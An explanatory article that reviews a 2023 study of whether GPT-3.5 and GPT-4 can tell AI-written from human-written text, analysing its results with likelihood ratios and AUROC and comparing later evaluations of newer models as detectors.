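# Can ChatGPT detect AI-generated text? The 2023 study by Bhattacharjee and Liu and the evidence since

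## What the 2023 study tested and what it found

AI-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Researchers worked on it before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but it became an everyday problem for teachers once any student could have a chatbot write an essay. Some teachers simply asked ChatGPT whether a text was AI-generated.

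In the best-known case, an instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce copied an agriculture class's essays into ChatGPT in spring 2023 and asked whether it had written them, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The instructor gave a zero to students whose work ChatGPT flagged and told the whole class to expect an "X", for incomplete, just after some of them had attended their graduation ceremony. One senior responded with Google Docs timestamps of her drafts. The university said that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the accusations, that several students had since been cleared and received their grades, and that one had admitted using ChatGPT. Several others wrote a new assignment while their diplomas were on hold. Fortune (2023) later wrote that the instructor had wrongly accused an entire class, which is slightly too strong because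 one student had admitted using ChatGPT.

ChatGPT has no record of its past writing to check when someone asks whether it wrote a text. Its language model computes a reply from the text in front of it, which doesn't include an essay it wrote last week for somebody else. OpenAI's *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* described ChatGPT's answers to this question as random, with "no basis in fact". The page that has since replaced it, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, still warns that ChatGPT cannot reliably determine whether it or any other AI wrote a text.

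A weaker possibility remains. Language models may write in a recognisable manner, and a model trained on enormous amounts of prose might respond to that manner without any memory of authorship. This is open to testing, since one can give the model texts of known origin and count its answers. Bhattacharjee and Liu (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, did so in August 2023. The two researchers, from Arizona State University, gave news articles to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models that then ran ChatGPT, and asked of each article whether a human or an AI had written it. (In their paper "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 alone.)

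A general language model asked in this way is a *prompted detector*. A *trained detector* learns to tell human from AI text from labelled examples. Bhattacharjee and Liu ran their prompted detectors *zero-shot*, without showing them any labelled examples first. The *generator* is the language model that wrote the AI text. If "AI" counts as the positive answer, a *false positive* is a human text labelled AI, the error that hurts an honest student, and a *false negative* is an AI text labelled human. Bhattacharjee and Liu use "false negatives" in this sense in their results, but in their closing section they mistakenly apply the term to human text that the model called AI.

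### The texts and the question

Most of the material came from TuringBench, a public dataset that predates ChatGPT. In *TURINGBENCH*, Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) collected about 10,000 news articles, mostly on politics, from outlets such as CNN and The Washington Post. They gave each headline to 19 text generators, and each generator wrote an article from it. The generators range from 82 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) and include GPT-1, several versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, and three sizes of GROVER, a model designed to write news.

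When preparing the data, Uchendu and colleagues deleted the word "CNN" from every article, including the human-written ones, because some generators overused it and were easy to identify. For the task of telling human from machine text, they also cut each test article to half its words. Bhattacharjee and Liu say only that they used the test portion of the data. If they used the halved articles, the detectors were classifying fragments, which were roughly sixty words long for most GPT-2 articles.

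The machine articles are crude by current standards. *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses newer generators, compares one of its samples with one from TuringBench and finds the older text much less realistic and easier to spot. People still struggled to spot the older text in 2021. Crowd workers recruited by Uchendu and colleagues scored 54% and 51% in two versions of the task, where guessing gives 50%.

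Bhattacharjee and Liu then added other kinds of human-written text: New York Times articles from the NeuralNews dataset, film reviews from IMDb, and tweets from the TweepFake dataset. They left out the machine-generated text in NeuralNews and TweepFake. They also made their own dataset, ChatNews, which has about 2,000 articles. To make it, they gave GPT-3.5 (the 14 March 2023 version) real headlines from the same sources as TuringBench and asked it to write matching news articles.

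Bhattacharjee and Liu used the 13 June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as a detector on test sets of around 2,000 articles, and also tested GPT-4 as it stood on 12 July. Because OpenAI limited the number of requests each user could send to GPT-4, they tested it on only the first 500 articles. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 so that the same article would get much the same answer every time.

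The wording of the question affected GPT-3.5's answers. Bhattacharjee and Liu tried a prompt that described the task, listed three permitted answers (generated by AI, written by human, unsure) and then gave the passage. GPT-3.5 did not keep to the list. It also mislabelled texts that it had labelled correctly, or called "unsure", under a plainer question. So they went back to the plainer question, "Is the following generated by an AI or written by a human", followed by the article, and classified the free-form replies as human-written, AI-generated or unclear. They give no figures comparing the two prompts. All the results below depend on a single wording, and the preliminary trials suggest that another would have changed them.

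Bhattacharjee and Liu show their results as bar charts and give rounded figures in the prose. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the two models labelled as AI-generated.

| Texts under test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI news, TuringBench | under half for most generators | 97–100% |
| Human news, TuringBench | about 4% | over 95% |
| Human news, NeuralNews | a small share | almost none |
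| Human film reviews, IMDb | about 6% | almost none |
| Human tweets, TweepFake | a small share | few |
| AI news by GPT-3.5, ChatNews | 2 of 2,000 articles | about 38% |

### GPT-3.5: few false alarms, many misses

GPT-3.5 recognised articles from six generators fairly well. It labelled as AI-generated about 90% of GPT-1's articles and about 75% of those by Transformer-XL, XLM, the smallest GROVER model and the two XLNet models. At least some of these articles were easy to detect. Uchendu and colleagues point out that XLNet pads its input in a way that tends to spoil its output, and the larger XLNet model was the easiest of the 19 generators for the detectors they tried.

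Elsewhere, GPT-3.5 missed many AI-generated articles and labeled many others "unclear." Bhattacharjee and Liu considered whether reversing its answers, so that "human" meant "AI" and vice versa, would make it a better detector. This would work if the detector were consistently wrong, but GPT-3.5 was right about as often as it was wrong on most generators' articles, so reversing its answers barely helped.

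GPT-3.5 rarely mistook human text for AI-generated text, whether it was news, reviews or tweets. But it labelled some human articles "unclear", so a 4% false positive rate does not mean that it recognised the other 96% as human. It is hard to tell how many were "unclear", because Bhattacharjee and Liu report very few such answers for the human articles in TuringBench but a significant portion when they compare all four human collections.

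They also found that GPT-3.5 mistook more articles for human writing as the generators got larger within the GPT and GROVER families, and they infer that larger models write more like people. The GROVER series is better evidence for this because it consists of three sizes of one model (124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters), while the GPT series mixes size with other changes. GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2 are almost the same size, at 117 and 124 million parameters, yet GPT-3.5 recognised GPT-1 best of all the generators, and the smallest GPT-2 is not among the six it recognised well. Length may have made GPT-1 easier to recognise, since its articles in TuringBench average 317 words and those of the four main GPT-2 models about 120, which gave the detector more text to work with. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because articles by another generator, CTRL, average 398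 words and were not among those GPT-3.5 recognised well.

GPT-3 is an exception to this pattern. It is more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, but GPT-3.5 missed fewer of its articles than the trend would predict. Bhattacharjee and Liu attribute this to the dataset, because a trained detector had also behaved oddly on the GPT-3 articles. *ConDA*, a paper from the same group a month later (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023), gives the figures. The group trained a separate detector on each of six generators. The GPT-3 detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 72 out of 100, while the other five scored 92 to 99. The researchers suspect that the GPT-3 articles are noisy and carry too little signal.

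This explanation doesn't fit the results very well. The GPT-3 articles were harder than usual for the trained detector and easier than expected for GPT-3.5, so the same noise would have to hurt one detector and help the other. The trained detector also had an AUROC of 0.988 on these articles. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value that high means that the detector's scores separated AI text from human text well, but its cutoff between "human" and "AI" was in the wrong place.

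ChatNews comes closest to what happened in Texas, because GPT-3.5 was judging text written by GPT-3.5. It labelled 2 of the 2,000 articles AI and more than half human, and gave an uncertain answer on the rest. Bhattacharjee and Liu suggest that the articles may be "essentially indistinguishable from actual human-written text", but the later paper counts against that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same prompt and model version to make a larger set of ChatGPT articles, then tested detectors trained on labelled articles by older generators and unlabelled ChatGPT articles. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.877, and the worst, trained on a different older generator, reached 0.626. So ChatGPT's writing did differ detectably from human writing, at least in news articles, but GPT-3.5's answers did not reflect the difference.

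ChatGPT flagged many essays for the instructor in Texas, which is unexpected given these numbers. But the instructor asked a different question, whether ChatGPT itself had written the text, and asked it about student essays, perhaps using a different version of the model.

### GPT-4: the reverse, on one dataset

On TuringBench, GPT-4 hardly ever gave an unclear answer and nearly always answered "AI". It therefore caught practically every machine-written article but also mislabelled practically every human one. Bhattacharjee and Liu call this performance degenerate and conclude that GPT-4 could not tell the two kinds of text apart on this dataset.

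GPT-4 did not lean towards "AI" on the other human texts. It was almost perfect on the New York Times articles and film reviews, and very good on the tweets, so something specific to the TuringBench articles must have caused the lean. Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect stray characters left over from collecting the articles, which are more common in TuringBench than in NeuralNews. The preparation of the dataset may also have contributed, since a CNN report reads strangely with every "CNN" deleted, as does an article that stops halfway. These explanations are plausible but untested, because Bhattacharjee and Liu did not clean up the articles and run the test again.

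GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on ChatNews, where it identified about 38% of the articles as AI-generated. But it gave the same label to a much larger share of the human-written CNN and Washington Post articles in TuringBench.

Bhattacharjee and Liu offer a second explanation, that GPT-4 was getting worse. They cite *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. As in the detection results, the errors were lopsided. Half of the numbers were prime, but the June version called nearly all of them composite.

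There is dispute over what that shows about decline. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay about an earlier form of the experiment that used only prime numbers, argues that GPT-4 had mostly just changed its default guess from "prime" in March to "composite" in June. But in later figures from Chen and colleagues, which cover both primes and composites, the March version gets most of each kind right. The dispute hardly matters for detecting AI text, because Bhattacharjee and Liu ran only one version of GPT-4 and had no earlier result of their own to compare it with.

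### What Bhattacharjee and Liu concluded

They draw five lessons from the experiments:

- GPT-3.5 is better and more reliable than GPT-4 at telling AI text from human text.
- GPT-4 seems extremely sensitive to noise in a dataset, such as the debris that comes with text scraped from the internet.
- GPT-4's performance is deteriorating over time, so its verdicts on human text may be unreliable.
- GPT-3.5 can identify human-written text reliably, and a larger detection system could use it for that part of the job.
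- Newer and larger models may be able to detect text by older ones, as GPT-4 did with some of ChatNews.

Bhattacharjee and Liu offer a hypothesis for later work about why GPT-3.5 did so much better on human text. Most of the training text for such models dates from 2021 or before, when people wrote nearly everything on the internet. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been trained on enough styles of human writing to recognize it well. They also propose trying prompts that include a few labelled examples, and combining several models or adding simpler classifiers.

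Bhattacharjee and Liu later published the paper in *ACM SIGKDD Explorations*, a periodical of the Association for Computing Machinery's data-mining group. In the abstract, they propose the indirect approach, in which a system solves one side of the problem and derives the other from it, but they do not report GPT-4's results.

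## Why a lean towards "human" is not the same as recognising human text

Bhattacharjee and Liu's indirect approach assumes that a text is probably human if GPT-3.5 calls it human. GPT-3.5 labelled only about 4% of human articles as AI, but that low error rate doesn't show that the assumption holds. A program that called every text human would score 100% on human articles without being able to tell them from AI text.

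A detector's score on human text alone depends on both its label skew and its discrimination, and doesn't separate them. *Label skew* is the detector's tendency to give one answer more often than the other, whatever the text. *Discrimination* is how differently it responds to human and AI texts, apart from any skew. Skew is like a sentry's readiness to raise the alarm, which is greater in wartime than in peacetime, while discrimination is like the sentry's hearing, which stays the same.

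### How much each verdict was worth

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests, and one tool they use is the *likelihood ratio*. For a detector's verdict, such as "human", this is the share of human texts that get the verdict divided by the share of AI texts that get it. A ratio of 1 means that the verdict carries no information, and a ratio below 1 means that it makes the other kind of text more likely. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a physical test for a shoulder injury that comes out positive for 66% of people with the injury and 64% of people without it. The ratio is 1.03, so a positive result gives the doctor almost no information. By the convention the paper cites, a ratio above 10 is strong evidence and one between 2 and 5 is weak.

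Bhattacharjee and Liu did not calculate likelihood ratios, but a rough one can be worked out from their percentages. GPT-3.5 answered "human" for at most 96% of the human articles in TuringBench and for over 50% of the ChatGPT articles in ChatNews. It was therefore at most 1.92 times (96/50) as likely to answer "human" for a human article as for a ChatGPT article. Given 1,000 articles of each kind, it would call at most 960 human articles and more than 500 ChatGPT articles "human". An article it called "human" would then have at most about a 66% chance of being human-written, up from 50% without its answer.

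How often GPT-3.5's "human" label is right also depends on the mix of texts. Given 100 human articles and 900 by ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 would label at most 96 of the human articles and more than 450 of the ChatGPT articles as human. A text with that label would then have at most an 18% chance of being human.

The "AI" verdict did worse on the ChatGPT articles. GPT-3.5 labelled 0.1% of ChatNews and about 4% of the human articles as AI, so it flagged human work about forty times as often as ChatGPT's. In an even mix of the two, an editor who acted on these flags would almost always be accusing someone who had written their own article. The verdict was strong evidence, however, when the AI text came from GPT-1. In an even mix of GPT-1 and human articles, about 96% of the texts that GPT-3.5 flagged would be by GPT-1.

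The table collects the ratios, with the human articles in TuringBench as the human side throughout.

| Verdict | AI texts | Given to the kind it names | Given to the other kind | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: "human" | ChatNews | at most 96% | over 50% | below 1.92 |
| GPT-3.5: "AI" | ChatNews | 0.1% | about 4% | about 0.025 |
| GPT-3.5: "AI" | GPT-1 | about 90% | about 4% | about 22 |
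| GPT-4: "AI" | all 19 TuringBench generators | 97–100% | over 95% | about 1 |
| GPT-4: "AI" | ChatNews | about 38% | over 95% | at most 0.4 |

GPT-3.5's discrimination thus depended on the generator, and it was poor on the one generator that students were actually using in 2023.

GPT-3.5's most informative answer on ChatNews may have been "unclear", which it gave for somewhat less than half of the dataset. *Likelihood ratios*, a medical article, defines a likelihood ratio for any result a test can give, not only yes or no. An "unclear" was decent evidence that ChatGPT had written the text if GPT-3.5 rarely gave that answer on human articles, but Bhattacharjee and Liu report how often it did so inconsistently. If it was often unclear on human articles, that evidence is weaker. The 66% would also be lower, because GPT-3.5 must then have answered "human" for fewer than 96% of the human articles.

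These numbers undermine the proposal to use GPT-3.5 to pick out human texts. The low false positive rate means that GPT-3.5 rarely labels a human text as AI. A filter's users need to know how likely a text is to be human when GPT-3.5 says it is, which depends on how many AI texts get through. Baeyens and colleagues criticise a related rule of thumb in medicine, that if a test rarely flags healthy people, a doctor can trust it when it does flag someone. They show that the rule fails when the condition is rare and weakens when the test misses many cases. The filter has even less support than this rule, because Bhattacharjee and Liu propose to trust GPT-3.5 when it doesn't flag a text, and the rule only covers cases that a test does flag.

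### The scores behind a verdict

Many detectors compute a score for each text and answer "AI" if it is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. The ROC curve plots these two rates against each other for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. *Deepfake*, a review of research on detecting faked media, explains that the most extreme thresholds put every sample in the same class and mark the two ends of the curve. Even a bad detector can therefore reach 100% on human text if its threshold is high enough. AUROC takes in all the thresholds, so a skew that only shifts every score by the same amount does not change it.

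AUROC can also reveal a difference that is hard to see in a plot. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues plotted how their trained detectors represented news articles, the human and ChatGPT articles lay so close together that the researchers called them "not separable". Yet the best detector gave the ChatGPT article the higher score in about 88% of human–ChatGPT pairs.

Bhattacharjee and Liu recorded GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers but no scores, so there is no ROC curve to draw. If each answer counts as either "AI" or "not AI", and ties count as half, AUROC is the average of the share of AI texts that the detector flags and the share of human texts that it doesn't. That average is about 0.5 for GPT-4 on TuringBench, the same as guessing, and about 0.48 for GPT-3.5 on ChatNews.

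This is also why reversing GPT-3.5's answers would help so little. Reversal turns an AUROC of 0.48 into 0.52, and only a detector far below 0.5 would benefit from it. Bhattacharjee and Liu's explanation covers only the AI texts, but the reversal would also apply to human ones. If every "human" answer became "AI", GPT-3.5 would go from flagging about 4% of the human articles as AI to flagging nearly all those it had got right.

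Later work with models whose internal probabilities can be inspected shows that two skewed detectors can perform very differently. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) asked several small models about human and AI answers to everyday questions, and computed scores from the probability each model gave to the possible replies. Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, strongly tended to reply "no" whatever the text. They changed the question so that "yes" meant human, and subtracted the model's average preference for "yes" or "no", measured over 50 prompts. Its AUROC was then 0.81 on both datasets, compared with between 0.36 and 0.71 in their first attempts. The subtraction can't explain the gain, because taking the same amount off every score leaves their order unchanged. The gain must have come from the new question or some other repair to the set-up.

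Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, typically gave scores of 0.75 to 0.80, well towards "AI". But it gave human and AI texts similar scores, and its AUROC was 0.52. Even with the best threshold, it classified only about 57% of the texts correctly. So a model that strongly favours one label may or may not be able to tell human and AI texts apart, and we can't tell from Bhattacharjee and Liu's counts which was true of GPT-4 on TuringBench.

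### Was GPT-3.5 really better than GPT-4?

The ranking of GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 depends on TuringBench, whose human articles contain artifacts from web scraping. The order changes when the human text is cleaner. GPT-4 flagged as AI-generated about 38% of the ChatNews articles, which ChatGPT wrote, and almost none of the New York Times articles. If "almost none" means 2%, the likelihood ratio of GPT-4's "AI" verdict is 19, nearly as high as GPT-3.5's best result. On ChatGPT's text, GPT-3.5's "AI" verdict was misleading.

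However, this comparison also has a weakness, because the texts come from different sources. ChatGPT wrote the ChatNews articles from CNN and Washington Post headlines, so they differ from New York Times articles in more than authorship. A detector that responded to a news outlet's subjects or house style could produce the same numbers.

GPT-4's nearly perfect results on the New York Times articles and film reviews, and its very good results on tweets, also come from tests with no AI text in them. GPT-4 could have been leaning towards "human" on those three collections, just as GPT-3.5 did. The 38% is the main evidence against that, and it is also the basis for the study's fifth lesson, that newer models may be able to detect text written by older ones. Cleaning up the CNN and Washington Post articles and running them alongside ChatNews would have been a fairer test.

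Flaws are common in datasets like TuringBench. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) surveys datasets that researchers and competitions use to test AI-text detectors. Every dataset failed at least one of the survey's quality checks, and the paper concludes that none gives a reliable estimate of how good a detector is.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

The idea that GPT-4 was getting worse comes from Chen and colleagues' work on prime numbers, whose first version also had a one-sided test set. Bhattacharjee and Liu mention performance drops of about 95%. This matches the original result, in which GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers in March 2023 and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have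 scored zero, even though neither can do arithmetic.

For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added the composite numbers that the earlier test had left out. They made 500 by multiplying pairs of primes, excluding any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not give the answer away. GPT-4's default answer had changed between March and June, but on this evidence it had no skill at telling primes from composites in either month.

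The reply was right about the first version, but GPT-4's score still fell after Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. The choice of composites could help reconcile the two results. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on their test, the same as GPT-4 in March. Neither side makes this calculation, and it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a shortcut. But a model that did would score well on Chen and colleagues' numbers and very badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

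The way GPT-4 answered did change. Chen and colleagues had told it to think step by step, and its replies shrank from an average of 638 characters in March to about 4 in June. When they left out that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%, so much of the decline came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change, but they distinguish what a model can do from how it responds to a particular prompt. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still reported no evidence that GPT-4's capabilities had degraded.

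Chen and colleagues did not test the detection of AI text, so their findings are not evidence that it declined. They also found that GPT-4 was better in June than in March at questions that require combining several facts, so not every change was a decline. A general decline would not explain Bhattacharjee and Liu's results either, because GPT-4 failed on the human texts of one dataset but did well on those of the other three in the same summer.

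### The same flaw in an earlier study

A test with only AI texts can make ChatGPT look like an excellent detector. In *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, Khalil and Er (2023) had ChatGPT write 50 short essays, then pasted them back and asked, "is this text generated by a chatbot?" It classified 46 as chatbot-generated. They report an accuracy of over 92% (46 out of 50 is exactly 92%) and suggest that asking an AI tool could be a simple and effective way to check essays.

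They included no human essays, so their result doesn't show how many of those ChatGPT would have wrongly flagged. If it had also said yes to 92% of human essays, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a yes would be no evidence that ChatGPT had written an essay. They also don't say whether they asked in a new conversation. In the original one, ChatGPT would have had the essays it wrote in its context.

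They found that ChatGPT did better than the plagiarism checkers Turnitin and iThenticate, which gave only 10 of the 50 essays a similarity score above 20%. But those tools check for passages that match existing sources, and an essay written entirely by AI can contain none.

ChatGPT recognised 46 of its own 50 essays in Khalil and Er's study, but only 2 of its own 2,000 news articles in Bhattacharjee and Liu's. The two studies used different questions, kinds of text and versions of the model, and any of these differences could have changed ChatGPT's default answer.

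### Why GPT-3.5 might lean towards "human"

Bhattacharjee and Liu hypothesise that GPT-3.5 did well on human text because it was trained on so much of it. GPT-3.5 may have learned human styles well enough to detect when a text departs from them, which would be discrimination. Or it may simply favour the answer "human" because people wrote nearly all of its training text, which would be skew.

The results for GPT-1 fit the first reading. The ChatNews results fit the second better, although GPT-3.5 answered "human" less often there than it probably did for human articles. The hypothesis does not explain GPT-4's lean towards "AI" on TuringBench, since Bhattacharjee and Liu apply it to newer language models in general. But it can be tested, because models trained since then have had far more AI-written text in their training data.

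The study's design limits how well it can support any of these explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor put prompt sensitivity first among the hard problems in evaluating language models, because a result may reflect the wording of a question more than the model. Bhattacharjee and Liu published results for only one prompt wording and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nineteen of their 20 generators predate ChatGPT, and every AI text they tested was a news article.

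## How later language models answer the same question

For about three years, researchers mostly regarded prompting language models as a poor way to detect AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites Bhattacharjee and Liu's paper and a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer for the finding that prompted models favour one label and do worse than trained detectors.

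The 2025 paper *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* is mainly about human readers. Its expert readers, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only 1 of 300 articles. The articles therefore contained enough evidence to tell whether a person or an AI wrote them, and the prompted models failed to use it.

*Know Thyself?* (October 2025) tested whether a model can name itself as the author of a text, which is closer to what the Texas instructor had asked. Most of the models almost never named themselves. Such a model will rarely attribute a student's essay to itself, but it will also rarely identify an essay it did write.

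### Old models in a new paper

Baidya and colleagues also reported a negative result in March 2026. They used two sets of human and AI answers to everyday questions. The AI answers came from ChatGPT in one set and from Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, in the other. AI answers tend to be longer, so the researchers paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length.

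Their method can show that a model distinguishes AI text from human text even when a count of its answers would not. Suppose a model gives "yes, an AI wrote this" a probability of 0.2 for one text and 0.1 for another. It will answer "no" both times, but the scores still rank the first text as more likely to be AI-written. This is how Llama-2-13B could reach an AUROC of 0.81 even though it tended to answer "no". When they had the model reason in writing before answering, its best AUROC was 0.898.

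GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.85 on the ChatGPT answers and 0.91 on the Mistral answers. Mistral-7B did poorly on the Mistral answers, even though it had written them. The best of the trained detectors scored at least 0.994 on texts that resembled their training texts.

Baidya and colleagues conclude that prompting a model to detect AI-generated text works far less well than training one to do it. But they tested the prompted models on small samples. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024 and Llama-2-13B in 2023, and the other open models they prompted had at most 14 billion parameters. Their conclusion does not cover the large models that people were using by March 2026.

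### The first signs of a change

Three months later, the blogger n8programs tested those models in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, using 50 human passages and 50 AI versions of such passages from a public dataset made by Pangram, a company that sells a trained detector. Each model had to reply in one word, without reasoning first if reasoning could be switched off. Pangram paid for the model use, and its chief executive, Max Spero, suggested the idea.

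| Model | Correct, of 100 passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 71% |
| GPT and Claude models of early 2026 | above 90% |

Half of the passages were human, so a model that favored one label regardless of the text would still score about 50%. With 100 passages, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but the later rise in scores is far too large to be chance.

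n8programs then put labelled examples in the prompt, as Bhattacharjee and Liu had proposed in 2023. With four human and four AI examples, GPT-4 went from 52% to 85%. It could evidently pick up the relevant differences in style, but without examples it did not connect them with the right labels.

By contrast, the small models that Baidya and colleagues prompted did worse when given examples. GPT-4 is much more capable than those models and probably better at learning from examples. Its examples also came from the same dataset as the test passages. The two tests used different measures, and this matters because examples can show a model where to draw the line between "human" and "AI", which improves its one-word answers but not its AUROC.

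To find the limits of newer models, the blogger n8programs collected passages that had twice fooled another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus. On 763 human and 763 AI passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 86.8% right without examples or reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 72.9%. With eight human and eight AI examples, they got 96.2% and 93.8%. The best set-up still mislabeled 35 of the 763 human passages (4.59%) as AI. The blogger considers that rate unacceptable even for casual use and recommends Pangram instead. Ordinary human writing should produce fewer false alarms, since these passages had all already misled a model, but the test doesn't show how many fewer.

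n8programs also describes a small trial by Adam Kucharski, who gave Claude ten stories by GPT-5.5 and ten of his own. Claude put the chance of AI authorship above 80% for each of the GPT-5.5 stories and at no more than 22% for each of his. But when Kucharski had GPT-5.5 "improve" his ten stories, only five of them changed from human to AI in Claude's judgement. Human text that an AI has rewritten remained the hard case in the much larger test that followed.

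### Seventy-two models on 24 datasets

By September 2026, two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were competitive with commercial detectors on AI prose, according to Desai and colleagues. This was the main result of *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?*, an evaluation on private writing samples that Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists with the date 30 September. Desai and colleagues set out to extend it in a paper dated 24 November. Their co-authors include Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who reported the 2025 result and so helped to overturn their own earlier finding.

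The test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, web pages and academic writing. It covered 72 language models released between July 2024 and November 2026. All of them judged a sample of 860 documents, and ten judged the full collection.

Every model got the same zero-shot prompt and one document, with no web access. The model has to judge who came up with the ideas and who wrote the prose. It has to list its evidence with quotations, say whether each item suggests a human or an AI and how strongly, weigh the items, and identify what decided its judgment. It then estimates, from 0 to 1, the share of the ideas and the share of the prose that came from an AI. A share of 0.5 or more counts as "AI".

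The headline accuracy is the average over the four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose. People wrote the prose in two of the four, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On prose, GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 55%, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 94%.

The next table shows how often some of the detectors correctly judged the prose in each case across the full collection. Fable 5.2 is missing because running it on everything would have cost too much.

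| Detector | Human ideas and prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas and prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 70% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81.8% | 2% | 91.1% | 68.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 95.8% | 58% | 56.0% | 25.8% |
| Pangram 4.1 (trained) | 99.9% | 96% | 96.7% | not scored |

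Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of the 9,687 English texts that Desai and colleagues were most confident humans had written, Carbon flagged one as AI-generated, Pangram none, and Opus 5.5 about ten (0.1%). In 2023, GPT-3.5 flagged about 4% of human-written news articles and missed nearly everything ChatGPT wrote.

Desai and colleagues counted a single false positive after excluding 2,002 human documents, including all the non-English ones, because they suspected machine translation or found AI-written summaries attached. Carbon's 99.7% on all 11,689 human documents implies about 35 errors, so nearly all of them were in the excluded group. Some of those may not be errors, if a machine did produce part of the text. But a teacher cannot remove doubtful documents before checking an essay, and messy text seems to have misled GPT-4 in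 2023.

The wording of the question matters less than it did for GPT-3.5, at least for GPT-6.1 Sol, the model tested with several prompts. On about 5,500 documents, it judged 88.3% of the prose correctly with a bare question and 89.8% with the full prompt. The full prompt helped much more with ideas, where accuracy rose from 85% to 97%.

### Where the newer detectors are weak

Most of the remaining errors involve human text rewritten by AI, as the last column of the table shows. This is partly because Desai and colleagues count a text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one dataset change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's own definition requires heavier editing, so they did not score Pangram on these texts.

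Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also lag behind. The best one on the 860-document sample, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 83% on prose. Some cheaper models still choose one label too often. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 tends to answer "human", much as GPT-3.5 did, and misses 44% of fully AI texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tends to answer "AI", and gave that label to 49 of 50 stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas.

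The older models probably tended to answer "human". Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, correctly classified the prose in only 30.5% of the 860 documents. People wrote the prose in 279 of them. Always answering "human" would therefore have scored 32%, and always answering "AI" would have scored 68%. This evidence is indirect because Desai and colleagues give no separate figures for human and AI prose for this model and count unreadable replies as wrong.

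Because the datasets are public, the test documents may also have been in the models' training data. To check, Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that people or language models wrote after both detectors had finished training. The detectors' accuracy on these stories was within two points of their accuracy on older fiction.

Results were less clear for news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. Carbon flagged 78% of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled AI and 0.5% of the 812 that it labelled human. Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of the first group and 1.8% of the second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, flagged about a fifth of the articles labelled human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so the figures measure each model's agreement with Pangram and can't show which detector was wrong when they disagreed.

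A detector might also use dates as a shortcut, assuming that a text mentioning only 2019 must be human. Opus 5.5 argued from dates in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. When it used the same argument on AI-rewritten human texts, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35%. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt, and the same was true of Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol.

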